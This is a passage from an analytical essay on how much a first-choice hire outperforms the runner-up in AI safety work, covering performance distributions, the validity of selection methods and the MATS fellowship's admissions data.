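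The objection also assumes that respondents gave the total value of a person's work, but they weren't told whether to subtract the salary that an empty role would save. If they did subtract it, and employing a junior person costs $100,000, the averages imply that the first choice's work is worth $372,222 before costs and the second choice's $283,485, or 76% as much. Rethink Priorities, however, seems to have read the answers as values before costs. It notes that the median value of a junior second choice, $95,000, may be close to what a hire costs an organisation, in which case hiring the second choice may often not be worthwhile.

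Respondents may also have exaggerated. Someone from the survey team commented that surveys had asked such questions in several ways over the years and always got very high valuations. If these were misleading, the commenter guessed that the cause was more likely something like social desirability than confusion. But exaggeration would inflate the one-third figure only if respondents overstated the first choice's lead over the second by a larger factor than the value of filling the role. A leader who doubled every answer to make the organisation's work look important would leave the ratio unchanged.

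The survey answers, a gap of a fifth or a quarter, fit a heavy tail and a normal distribution with a high hiring bar equally well. In a pool of 1,000, a typical ratio of 1.25 or 1.33 corresponds to a lognormal distribution with σ between about 0.8 and 1, while the normal row of the table gives only 1.05. However, the table measures value from zero output, and the respondents measured it from the point where hiring someone is no better than hiring nobody. With 1,000 normally distributed applicants, a gap of 0.29 SD is a fifth of the first choice's value if that break-even point is 1.8 SD above the average applicant. Hiring any of the bottom 96% or so would then be worse than hiring nobody. Employers who complain that almost nobody in a large pool meets their standards are describing something like this.

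The survey also asked only about neighbouring candidates. A commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that leaders were comparing their first and second choices after an extensive evaluation. An employer that skipped the evaluation might end up with its tenth choice, or someone worse. If quality is lognormally distributed with σ = 1 in a pool of 1,000 applicants, the best is typically about 2.5 times as good as the tenth.

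### When a few people account for most of the value

Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for AI safety training programmes thinks of a programme of fifteen as being mostly for its three best participants, and expects those three to have more impact than the other twelve combined. Fellowships and training programmes have many places, so their applicants may seem the most replaceable, and this selector agrees that the 15th and 16th candidates differ little. The programme takes fifteen people partly because nobody knows in advance exactly who the top three will be, and partly because each extra person adds little cost.

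If the distribution of impact has a heavy enough tail, the best applicant can stand out even when applicants further down the ranking are nearly equal. In a lognormal pool of 100 applicants, σ has to be about 1.5 before the top three are expected to have more impact than the next twelve combined. Each standard deviation then multiplies impact by 4.5, a much wider spread than in the 80,000 Hours example. Under a power law, α has to be about 1.7 or lower for the same result. With σ at 1.5, the first applicant is typically 70% better than the second, while the 15th is only about 6% better than the 16th, a difference no selector could detect.

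The selector called the estimate rough and circumstantial. It is also an estimate of impact, which could be far more unequal than ability if the three best participants go on to found organisations or lead teams. One piece of evidence was that the selector could not recall anyone rated in the bottom tenth of those admitted turning out to be in the top tenth. But with 15 participants, each of those groups contains only one or two people, so that would seldom happen even if the ratings were poor.

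If the selector is right, studying the people just above and below the cutoff would miss most of a programme's value. If the last person admitted dropped out, the programme would lose almost nothing, because the next applicant, ranked 16th, is almost as strong. If one of the top three dropped out, the same applicant would take the place, but the programme would lose far more.

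## How unequal performance is in research and other complex jobs

A larger applicant pool can widen the gap between the best and second-best candidates if performance has a heavy tail, but not if it follows a normal distribution. Psychologists have argued since 2012 about which is more common, using data from jobs where output is easy to count. None of their studies covers AI safety staff, so anyone applying the results has to judge which of the studied jobs resemble AI safety work.

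### Counting papers, awards and points

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, challenged the assumption that individual performance follows a bell curve. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For researchers, they took the top five journals in each of 54 fields and counted the articles each author published there over nine and a half years. They mostly counted award nominations for entertainers, time in office for politicians, and goals, points or wins for athletes. They left out jobs where a supervisor's rating was the only measure, because employers often push supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve.

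O'Boyle and Aguinis fitted a normal distribution and a power law to each of the 198 samples, and the power law fit better in 186 of them. Among 25,006 agriculture researchers, for instance, a normal distribution predicts that about 35 people would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Eleven of the twelve exceptions were groups of politicians. O'Boyle and Aguinis suggest that elections hide differences, since a legislator who wins by 1% gets the same extra term as one who wins by 25%.

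The normal distribution was unlikely to fit best in this comparison. The sample included only people who had published in those journals, so everyone had at least one article. But the agriculture researchers averaged 1.91 articles with an SD of 2.54, and a normal curve with those values gives nearly a quarter of them fewer than zero. The curve was therefore bound to fit badly at the low end, regardless of how well it fit the top.

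The choice of measure also matters. O'Boyle and Aguinis used career points for 3,932 players in the NBA, the American basketball league. The average was 2,671 and the SD was 4,308, which is extremely unequal. Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in 2014 with other measures. *How much does performance differ between people*, a review by Daniel and Todd (2021), lists two of them as thin-tailed: the points NBA players score per minute on court, and the average time call-centre employees spend on a call.

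A player's career total is their scoring rate multiplied by their minutes per season and the number of seasons they play, and better players tend to get more minutes and have longer careers. If one player scores 20% more per minute than another, gets twice the playing time each season and lasts three times as long, their career total is 7.2 times as high. mathbabe's *If you redefine “performance,” magical things happen* (2015) also criticises how O’Boyle and Aguinis define performance. They did check whether long careers explained their result, by looking at single teams in a single season. The power law still fitted better in 84 of 94 cases, but each team had only 9 to 30 athletes, and playing time also varies between players within a season.

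For an employer comparing two candidates, rate of output is usually a better guide than career total, because the total also reflects opportunities, such as a post and working hours, that the employer would give to whoever it hired.

### Which kind of heavy tail

Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) ran a fairer test in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*. They compared how well seven distributions fit 229 samples, which covered about 625,000 people in total, including bank tellers, grocery checkers and call-centre staff as well as film directors and athletes. A distribution with an exponential tail fit best in 75% of the samples.

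With a purely exponential distribution, the average gap between first and second is the same however many people apply, which supports neither side of the argument about large pools. But Joo and colleagues also count a second distribution as having an exponential tail. This one starts like a power law and then falls faster, and its tail can be as heavy as a lognormal's or lighter than an exponential's. The 75% figure is therefore evidence against pure power laws, but it doesn't establish how far ahead the best person usually is.

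To illustrate the shapes, they drew one sample of 1,000 values from each distribution. The highest value beat the second highest by 19% in the exponential sample and by 20% in the lognormal one. The lognormal lead was small by chance. With the σ of 2 that they used, the typical lead in a sample that size is nearly 80%.

Joo and colleagues link each distribution to a process that could produce it. People who work at different steady rates produce an exponential tail. A lognormal distribution appears when early success makes later success easier, as when having many signatures helps a campaigner collect more. Power laws come from unpredictable jumps, such as a breakthrough that unlocks several of a scientist's connected projects at once. Joo and colleagues add that past output can't show which of the scientists with connected projects will make the next jump. Two scientists could then differ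 enormously in what they later produce, and an employer would have no way of knowing which one to hire.

More than one of these processes can operate in the same job, so the shape of the distribution alone is weak evidence of the cause. Daniel and Todd give these studies little weight. They doubt the statistical methods and point out that it is rarely possible to tell a lognormal distribution from a power law in real data.

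### Simple and complex jobs

Output varies more in complex jobs than in simple ones. Daniel and Todd report estimates for job applicants from a 1990 study by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch. The standard deviation (SD) of output is 19% of the average in low-complexity jobs such as mail carrier, 32% in medium-complexity jobs such as cook, and 48% in high-complexity jobs such as physician or attorney. Someone 2 SD above average therefore produces 39% more than the average applicant in low-complexity jobs and 95% more in high-complexity ones.

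Output looked normally distributed in the low- and medium-complexity jobs but not in the high-complexity ones, and Hunter and his colleagues didn't say how it was distributed there. In 2019, 80,000 Hours had seen some evidence that even doctors' output is normally distributed, but suspected heavier tails in the most difficult and creative work, such as academic research.

One explanation for heavier tails in research is that the effects of different skills multiply. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley listed eight abilities needed to publish a paper, from thinking of a good problem to persisting with revisions. Someone 10% better than a colleague at all eight would publish 2.1 times as much if the abilities multiply, but only 10% more if they add up. Shockley called his explanation speculation. Studies of ordinary jobs have disagreed about whether traits add or multiply, and a 2017 meta-analysis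 favoured adding. But Daniel and Todd note that such studies rarely include work like science or senior management.

They also warn against treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property. They suggest asking how much of the total comes from the top 1%.

| Measure | Share of the total from the top 1% |
| --- | --- |
| Output in low-complexity jobs | 3.0% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs | 3.7% |
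| Papers over a scientist's career | 4.0% |
| Citations over a scientist's career | 7.2% |
| Income worldwide | 21% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, by author | 46% |
| Founders' equity in companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor | over 80% |

The groups differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. For example, the scientists all had long publishing careers, and the authors had all spent at least six weeks on the list. Even so, the distribution of papers per scientist is heavy-tailed but barely more top-heavy than the normal distribution for cooks. An employer who knows only that research output is heavy-tailed can't tell whether researchers differ about as much as these scientists do in papers written or as much as start-up founders do.

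### Differences that show in advance

Employers have to choose candidates before seeing them do the job, so Daniel and Todd distinguish ex-post performance, measured afterwards, from ex-ante performance, the best prediction anyone could make beforehand. Lottery winnings, for example, are extremely unequal after the draw, but each player's expected winnings before it depend only on how many tickets they hold. If everyone holds between one and five tickets, nobody's expected winnings are more than five times anyone else's.

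The same reasoning applies to jobs. Suppose performance is skill multiplied by luck, where luck is independent of skill and nobody can predict it. Then

expected performance = skill × average luck

Average luck is the same for everyone, so predicted performance is distributed in the same way as skill. If skill is normally distributed, predicted performance is too, even when a few people end up with most of the success. Data on results alone therefore can't show how unequal two candidates are when an employer chooses between them.

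The best evidence comes from science. Daniel and Todd describe a 2016 study by Sinatra and colleagues of 2,887 physicists with long publishing careers. In the study's model, a paper's citations are the product of an ability factor, which stays the same throughout a physicist's career, and luck, which varies from paper to paper. The top 1% of physicists by ability have at least 2.9 times the median ability factor, and the luckiest 1% of papers have at least 9.4 times the median luck. On a logarithmic scale, these figures imply that luck accounts for about four fifths of the variation in citations to a single paper. Luck largely averages out over a whole career, and most of the difference between physicists' total citations comes from the ability factor.

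The ability factor is partly predictable. Estimates based on a physicist's early papers picked out future Nobel prize winners better than the number of papers or citations did. But for about 40% of the most productive scientists, a forecast from the first 20 papers missed the later Hirsch index, a common measure of citation success, by more than 2 SD. The estimates also rely on citations counted ten years after publication, so one based on someone's first six years of papers is available only after 16 years, and employers have nothing similar for recent graduates.

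Some differences already show up in school. Agarwal and Gaulé found in 2018 that each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with a maximum score of 42, is associated with 4.5% more mathematics citations later on. If that compounds, ten extra points are associated with 55% more citations.

Daniel and Todd's best guess after their review was still that predicted performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work, though they called this debatable and had become slightly less confident that extreme cases are common. Todd says in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) that people often fail to appreciate these differences and also often oversell them.

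### Why citations can overstate ability

Luck inflates differences in citations most when people have written only a few papers. Cumulative advantage, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, also adds to these differences because success brings more success. A well-known scientist's next paper attracts readers because of the name on it, and they may cite it. Sinatra and colleagues' ability factor could include some of this effect, because it captures anything that raises a physicist's citations throughout a career. That might be talent, but it might also be a position at a famous laboratory, which the physicist would not keep after moving to a new employer.

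Another problem is that O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every author full credit for an article, so someone who made a small contribution to ten papers ranks above someone who wrote five alone. But even when Petersen, Wang and Stanley divided the citations to each *Nature* paper among its co-authors, the top 1% of scientists in a group with roughly above-average totals had 26% of the group's citations.

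*The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) describes data from the Software Engineering Institute which suggest that the best programmers are less than ten times as productive as others, the figure employers often claim. Half of the variation in the effort a program took came from lasting differences in skill, and the other half came from day-to-day variation in each programmer's work. The same people were seldom best or worst each time. If "half the variation" means half the variance, the SD of lasting skill is about 71% of the SD across programmers timed on a single task. Most of the extreme results were very poor performances, which widen the overall spread but don't put the best programmer further ahead of the second best.

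Some measures understate differences in performance instead. Box-office takings can show that one film is a hundred times as successful as another, but film ratings can't, because they stop at ten. Paper counts have the same weakness, because a major discovery and a minor result each count as one paper.

### The gap in a pool of 200

The figures for job complexity and for physicists can each be used to estimate the gap in output between the first and second choice. With 200 applicants and normally distributed performance, the gap averages 0.33 SD. In a medium-complexity job, where one SD is 32% of average output, that is about 11% of what the average applicant would produce.

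If output in high-complexity jobs is lognormally distributed, an SD of 48% of the average means σ is about 0.45. This is close to the σ of about 0.46 for the physicists' ability factor, but the match may be a coincidence, since the first figure comes from output in jobs such as medicine and law and the second from citations in physics. The table also shows high-complexity jobs under a normal distribution, and the physicists' total citations, which have a σ of about 0.87.

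| Finding | Assumed distribution | Average gap, as a share of average output | Typical ratio of first to second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium-complexity jobs | Normal | 11% | 1.06 |
| High-complexity jobs | Normal | 16% | 1.07 |
| High-complexity jobs | Lognormal | 46% | 1.16 |
| Physicists' ability factor | Lognormal | 48% | 1.16 |
| Physicists' total citations | Lognormal | 218% | 1.33 |

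The gap in ability is less than a quarter of the gap in total citations, because total citations also depend on luck and on how many papers a physicist wrote. Some of the difference in the number of papers surely reflects real differences in productivity, so the gap that matters to an employer probably lies between the last two rows.

With σ at 0.46, going from 200 applicants to 1,000 widens the average gap between the first and second choice by only about 9%. If these figures are right for complex jobs, the first choice is noticeably better than the second, and by about the same amount whether hundreds or thousands of people applied.

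A lead of 16% is smaller than the fifth or quarter of a role's value implied by typical answers to the Rethink Priorities survey, but it is measured from zero output. If hiring the median applicant would be no better than leaving the post empty, the same lead is about a fifth of the value the first choice adds. With a normal distribution, the gap in a pool of 200 reaches a fifth only if hiring about 86% of the applicants would be worse than leaving the post empty.

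A lead of that size would be hard to see after hiring. If one physicist's ability factor is 16% higher than another's, their next paper has only a 54% chance of getting more citations than the other's. After 20 papers each, the better physicist has the higher average citation count on a logarithmic scale about 69% of the time. An employer that hired both could watch them for years and still think the weaker one was better.

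### Whether the spread holds among applicants

The complexity figures are for applicants, but the physicists had all published regularly for at least 20 years, and people at that stage may differ from each other more or less than applicants for one job do. The 10% narrowing that Sackett and Ostgaard found in single-job applicant pools would make little difference, since reducing σ by a tenth lowers the typical lead from 16% to 15%.

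Daniel and Todd raise the opposite possibility, that elite groups are more unequal than the general population. The richest 1% of American households held 34% of household wealth in 2010, but among Americans worth more than $600 million in 2003, the top 1% held 68% of the group's wealth. They suggest that people in elite groups have had more time for early success to lead to further success, and that more factors affect how well they do. If this is generally true, first choices would be further ahead in the most competitive jobs. However, the very rich were selected by wealth, the same thing being measured, so the group includes only the tail of the distribution, whereas job applicants aren't selected by their future performance.

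Other employers may also have taken the best people already. *Recruiting Talent*, by Board, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Sadzik, presents a theoretical model of a labour market in which the best-paying employer picks first and each lower-paying employer picks from the workers who are left. Workers are either talented or untalented. Talented workers always pass an employer's test, and untalented ones sometimes do. If 10% of applicants are talented and the test rejects 80% of the others, 36% of the people who pass are talented. For an employer that picks later and has only 2% talented applicants, the same test gives 9%.

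The model has only two levels of talent, so it can't be used to estimate a typical gap between first and second choice, but it shows why the gap could be zero or large. The first and second choices are equally poor if earlier employers have taken every talented worker, but if those employers missed one, that person is much better than the rest. An AI safety charity that pays less than the AI companies might face either situation, depending on how many applicants care mainly about pay.

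### Small differences in large positions

Even a small difference in performance can cost a lot of money in a job with large responsibilities. Gabaix and Landier used this idea in a 2008 model of chief executives' pay. In the model, the most talented executives run the largest companies, so small differences in talent can lead to large differences in pay. If one executive would make a company worth 0.1% more than another, choosing the better one adds $50,000 at a company worth $50 million and $50 million at a company worth $50 billion.

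Their model compares executives at different ranks who run companies of different sizes, while a hiring round compares two people for the same post. A bigger post multiplies the value of both candidates' work equally. This increases the value lost if the first choice is lost, but it doesn't change the ratio between the value of the two candidates' work or make the best candidate stand out more as the pool grows.

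Giving the most able people the largest projects also makes track records a misleading measure of ability. If the best grantmaker gets the largest budget, for example, the good that grantmakers achieve will vary much more than their judgement does. An employer who judges ability by those records will overestimate how much its two finalists would differ if both managed the same budget.

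## Whether selectors can tell who is best

The gaps calculated so far assume that the employer knows each candidate's true quality. In practice, employers rank applicants on test scores, interviews and impressions, which predict performance imperfectly. If these predict poorly enough, the order of the top few candidates is little guide to who is best, even in a job where people differ enormously. This can hold whether quality follows a normal distribution or a heavy-tailed one.

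### How errors shrink the gap

Suppose scores and performance are both normally distributed, each measured in SDs from the average applicant, and let r be the validity. Someone who scores s then performs at r × s on average. Their actual performance also depends on things the selector didn't measure, which scatter it around that average with an SD of √(1 − r²). These unmeasured influences are as likely to favour the second choice as the first, so they cancel out of the expected difference:

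expected performance gap = validity × score gap

With 100 applicants, the top two scores are 0.36 SD apart on average. At a validity of 0.5, the employer should expect the first choice to perform 0.18 SD better than the second.

Under the same model, the runner-up is better than the first choice about 44% of the time when the validity, r, is 0.5. The difference between the two candidates' unmeasured influences has an SD of √(2 × (1 − r²)), or 1.22, and the first choice's expected lead is only 0.15 times that. When r is 0.3, the expected lead is 0.11 SD and the runner-up is better 47% of the time.

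Two candidates can differ widely even when the expected gap between them is small. At a validity of 0.5 they differ by about 1 SD on average, but either one may be better. In the junior post where an SD was worth at least $40,000 a year, the two candidates' work would typically differ by about $40,000. The employer can expect to gain only $7,200 by getting its first choice, because it so often ranks them in the wrong order. The smaller figure is the relevant one for deciding how much to raise an offer.

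The best of 100 applicants performs 2.51 SD above average, but at a validity of 0.5, the applicant with the highest score performs only 1.25 SD above it. That shortfall is seven times the expected loss when the first choice declines.

Errors do more damage under a heavy tail. If performance is lognormal, and r is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of performance, then expected performance rises with the score as if σ were only r × σ:

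expected ratio of first to second = e^(r × σ × score gap)

The table uses a score gap of 0.36 SD for the second, third and fourth columns and a σ of 1 for the lognormal columns. The last two columns are in multiples of the median applicant's output.

| Validity | Expected gap, normal (SD) | Chance the runner-up is better | Expected ratio, lognormal | Lognormal gap, 100 applicants | Lognormal gap, 1,000 applicants |
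| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | 0% | 1.43 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 44% | 1.20 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 47% | 1.11 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The chance that the runner-up is better is the same under both distributions, since the ranking doesn't change.

With perfect measurement, going from 100 applicants to 1,000 widens the lognormal gap by 65%. At a validity of 0.5 the expected gap widens by about a sixth, and at 0.3 it doesn't widen at all. With the σ of 0.46 estimated for physicists' ability, a larger pool slightly narrows the gap even at a validity of 0.5. So even with a heavy tail, a bigger pool makes the first choice harder to replace only if the selectors are good at spotting who is in the tail.

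### How well the usual methods predict performance

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded that selection measures are much more weakly related to performance than earlier reviews had claimed. Their follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), compares the new estimates with those that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. The last column of the table below applies the formula to a score gap of 0.36 SD.

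| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance the runner-up is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 45% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 46% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 46% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 47% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 48% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 49% |

Much of the fall comes from how researchers had corrected for range restriction, the way hiring narrows the range of scores. Earlier reviews estimated this narrowing from studies that tested applicants and followed up those who got the job, where it can be severe. But about 80% of the studies tested people already in the job. The narrowing is usually slight among current staff, because employers had mostly hired them on other grounds, so applying the same correction to every study made the methods look too good.

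Oh, Le and Roth objected that the narrowing can be large among current staff too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only if the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer and the test correlates above 0.7 with whatever the employer originally hired on. They doubt that the typical study met both conditions. AI safety employers often hire far fewer than a tenth of their applicants, so the dispute matters more for them than for most. If a test closely matches the way they choose people, its correlation with job performance could be weak among the people they hired but much stronger among applicants.

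Other recent work also points to lower figures, at least for cognitive ability. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* estimates the validity of ability tests at 0.22, based on 153 samples collected this century. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attribute part of the earlier overestimate to using national norms instead of the spread of scores in recent local applicant pools.

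An employer can do better than any single method in the table by combining several. Sackett and colleagues tried every combination of one to five common methods and got an average validity of 0.47. With six methods it was 0.61, but even at that validity the runner-up is the better candidate 42% of the time. Validity also varies a lot between employers. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of values run from 0.18 to 0.66. Two of the better methods, work samples and job knowledge tests, don't suit jobs where people learn the skills after they start, as many junior researchers do.

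### What MATS's own data show

The most detailed evidence from AI safety is a website of 31 analyses of how MATS selects its fellows, dated 10 May 2026. The site names no author, but it very probably came from inside MATS, because the writer had access to internal application data and mentors' ratings and recommends changes to the next round in the first person. An AI system may have done part of the analysis, since the site mentions "project memory" and a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. The written conclusions don't always match the tables, and the tables are more reliable where they differ.

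MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses what MATS knew about fellows when they applied, such as education, coding scores and reviewers' marks, to predict how mentors later rated them. The application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. The text describes all three figures as "under 25%", though two are higher. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, a summary of the same work, gives the first two cohorts' sample sizes as 37 and 58.

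These percentages are squared correlations, and their square roots are 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. The last two would be respectable validities for any selection method, though MATS concludes from the percentages that selecting from applications is fundamentally hard.

These correlations are probably too high, because a regression with many predictors and few people partly fits noise. MATS lists at least seven predictors for the two later cohorts, and the standard adjustment for seven reduces their correlations to about 0.51 and 0.39. The first cohort had at least three predictors, and the same adjustment reduces its correlation to about 0.16 or less. Range restriction, however, lowers the correlations, since only people who got in have ratings. The results are compatible with a validity of 0.5 among all applicants, but also with a much lower one.

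MATS also says that ranking people within the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. That is about right for applicants ranked next to each other, but too strong for applicants ranked further apart. At a validity of 0.5, applicants ranked in the top tenth would outperform those in the next tenth by 0.36 SD on average.

#### A coding test that predicted admission

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a commercial coding test that applicants took in the same three cohorts. In 70 to 78% of pairs made up of one applicant who passed selection and one who didn't, the one who passed had the higher coding score. Among the fellows, the correlation between coding scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS calls this a robust finding and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

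Range restriction could explain some of it. Someone who gets in despite a weak coding score usually has other strengths, and those strengths raise their ratings. Suppose MATS admits a tenth of applicants on an overall judgement that correlates 0.4 with the coding score and 0.5 with later ratings. If coding scores correlated 0.2 with later ratings among all applicants, they would correlate only 0.04 among fellows. A correlation of 0.3 would fall to 0.16. The three cohorts together average −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14, so on these assumptions the correlation among applicants could be 0.2 but is unlikely to be 0.3. Even at 0.2, the score would be a weak reason to prefer one finalist to another.

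#### A score that barely matched another test

For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS combined research skills, technical skills and soft skills into one central score. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares that score with results on a five-hour engineering test, designed separately by a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI ran jointly. Among the 87 people who took the test, the correlation was 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26).

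All 87 had already passed several stages, so their central scores varied less than the full pool's. Half the central score is for research skills and 15% for soft skills, neither of which an engineering test is meant to measure. A test score also isn't the same as job performance. Still, if two sensible assessments barely agree, who comes first depends heavily on which one the employer uses.

The central score helped predict which applicants the streams would choose. In the empirical research track, 82% of the time, an applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than one whom no stream ranked. MATS reports that this figure fell to 68% among applicants who reached the final stage. The 82% figure is partly automatic, because most applicants with low scores never reached the streams.

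MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* splits 575 finalists in one track into tenths by central score. From the lowest tenth to the highest, the share listed with an offer was 19, 7, 30, 2, 28, 16, 26, 28, 35 and 38%. Those shares amount to 130 people, more than the roughly 120 offers MATS made across all tracks. They are also identical to the shares of finalists whom a stream ranked, so the offer figures probably include people on waitlists.

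A cutoff at the 40th percentile would have removed 33 of the 130 successful finalists, about a quarter. Yet the text describes "a strong floor" below which applicants almost never succeed, and suggests that a cutoff around the 30th to 40th percentile would lose nobody with a real chance. MATS may have advanced some of these 33 by exception despite low scores, which would explain why the lowest tenth did better than the second and fourth. The highest two tenths had 22 and 20 successful finalists, so moving up from one to the other made almost no difference.

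#### What the ratings measure

Most of these comparisons depend on mentors' ratings, which have their own problems. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. According to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in these four ratings, though the paper's text gives the upper figure as 80%. If every pair of ratings is equally correlated, the 60 to 69% range implies a correlation of about 0.47 to 0.59 between any two.

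MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. But good fellows may really be good at all four things, and the data are consistent with both explanations. Mentors were also rating fellows they had chosen. If they tend to stand by their choices, whatever impressed them in the application will seem to predict performance better than it does.

Publications are a more objective outcome. MATS reports that reviewers' marks for an applicant's publication record were the most consistent predictor of both later ratings and later publications. The link with later publications may partly reflect opportunity, since someone with an active group of co-authors will probably keep publishing whether or not they are the better researcher.

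Selectors in other fields have the same trouble. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied programmes that train people as both doctors and scientists, and found that nothing they measured about applicants predicted performance in the programme, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths. These students had already passed a demanding selection, so the result is better evidence about choosing among strong candidates than about telling strong candidates from weak ones.

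### References and work trials

Many AI safety employers trust references and past collaboration more than interviews. This is a sensible response to poor tests, because a colleague may have watched the person work for months. It is unclear how much better references predict performance, and the estimates from Sackett and colleagues don't cover references or long trials. In MATS's data, references from people at AI safety organisations were the type most strongly linked to selection. They were also modestly linked to mentors' ratings, but most of that link disappeared once MATS accounted for other information about the applicant.

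References are also hard to compare. One person MATS interviewed complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. Several employers wanted fellowship mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of research taste, speed, communication and independence instead. An employer can better judge a mentor's praise if that mentor has rated 20 fellows on the same form.

Employers told MATS that even three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Yet some of them also asked for four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. The best applicant is often not among the finalists, so short trials may be worth more than long ones if they bring in candidates the employer would otherwise have missed and long trials mainly improve the choice between two finalists.

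In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023), Beth Barnes, who ran an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, describes feeling very uncertain about most of her hiring decisions, even after extended trials. She mostly wanted to know how fast people would improve, which is harder to see than what they can already do. Their performance also seemed to depend on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. By her own reckoning, Barnes had herself twice come close to being fired, when a manager chose not to continue working with her.

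The same article includes a rare attempt by a selector to check past judgements. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 and rated how promising each had seemed then and seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05 and the SD of the changes was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8. The correlation between the two sets of ratings would be about 0.35 if both had an SD of 1.2, and 0.58 if both had an SD of 1.5.

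The researcher had first rated the two people who now seemed most promising as "somewhat above average" and "below average". Those with the highest first ratings had mostly held steady or slipped a little, as the shrinkage formula predicts. However, the researcher filled in the first ratings from memory, and hindsight has probably made them look more accurate than they were. Each first rating was also based on a single meeting, which is less evidence than most employers have.

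More assessment helps if each assessment has different errors. Suppose each one measures true performance plus random error and has a validity of 0.5. The average of four would have a validity of 0.76. A score gap of 0.36 SD would then mean an expected performance gap of 0.27 SD, and the runner-up would be the better performer 38% of the time. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a candidate who interviews well may impress all four assessors for the same irrelevant reason.

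### Studying people near the cutoff

AI safety programmes could learn more about how well they judge applicants by following up the people they reject. In 2026, an evaluation specialist new to the field audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison of the people it admitted with those it rejected. The specialist proposed a regression discontinuity study, which compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. These two groups should be almost equally able, so if the admitted group does much better afterwards, the programme probably helped it.

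Programmes hold the scores, and employment and publications are often public. The main outcome would be whether someone was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Because few people fall near any one cutoff, several programmes would need to combine their data. They would also need past applicants' consent, or another legal basis for using the data this way.

Someone else suggested going further and choosing the fellows for one round by lottery from among the best applicants. Ryan Kidd of MATS doubted the results would justify the drawbacks. He expects very powerful AI within a few years, so he thought even slightly weaker fellows could do serious harm by wasting the best mentors' time. Mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept someone they don't want. The outcomes MATS cares about most, such as new organisations and important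 research, also tend to appear 6 to 18 months after a fellowship ends.

The specialist replied that these objections support the retrospective study, which needs no lottery and gives no mentor an unwanted fellow. Another person defended the lottery, arguing that the order among the best applicants is mostly noise, so choosing partly by chance would be fair if everyone knew the rules beforehand. The person who had proposed the lottery agreed about the noise but still thought it would feel unfair to rank first and lose a place by chance.

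The shrinkage formula gives a rough estimate of how much a lottery would lower fellows' performance. Suppose MATS drew 120 fellows at random from the top 240 of its 2,203 applicants instead of taking the top 120. On a single normal scale with a validity of 0.5, the average fellow would perform about 0.16 SD worse. That is close to the expected loss from hiring the second choice from a pool of 100, but it would apply to the average fellow across a whole cohort, so Kidd's worry has some basis. A lottery for only the last 20 places, among the 40 people nearest the cutoff, would lower expected performance in those places by about 0.02 SD each. But it would take many rounds to learn anything from this smaller lottery, because a study with 20 people in each group would reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 SD or more, compared with 0.36 SD for the full lottery.

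#### What the studies would reveal about the gap

A difference in outcomes between people just above and just below the cutoff would measure the programme's effect. It would provide almost no evidence of how much better the first choice is than the second, because the method depends on the two groups being nearly equal to begin with. The size of the effect also wouldn't show how well the programme selects people, since a programme that chose almost at random could still greatly improve their careers.

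Researchers could test selection by comparing people who were all admitted or all rejected. If rejected applicants with higher scores later do better than those with lower scores, the scores have some predictive value, and the programme can't explain the difference. A lottery would allow the same comparison among the people who got in. In the full MATS example, a validity of 0.5 among all applicants would appear as a correlation of roughly 0.23 within the top tenth. A study of 240 people would very probably detect that correlation, provided researchers could measure the outcome in the same way for lottery winners and losers.

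Having a job in the field is a poor measure of whether selectors picked the best applicants. Two people may both be working in AI safety 18 months later even if one is doing far more valuable work. Having a panel of experts judge people's research would be more informative, though rejected applicants might have had less time and support to produce any.

The top of the ranking is the hardest part to study. A programme never rejects its three strongest applicants, so a study of the cutoff has nobody to compare them with. The specialist replied that these people would probably have found good jobs anyway, so the programme's effect on marginal applicants matters more. That may be right about the programme, but it doesn't show how far ahead the top applicants are. A lottery that included them would be more useful, though mentors would like that version least.

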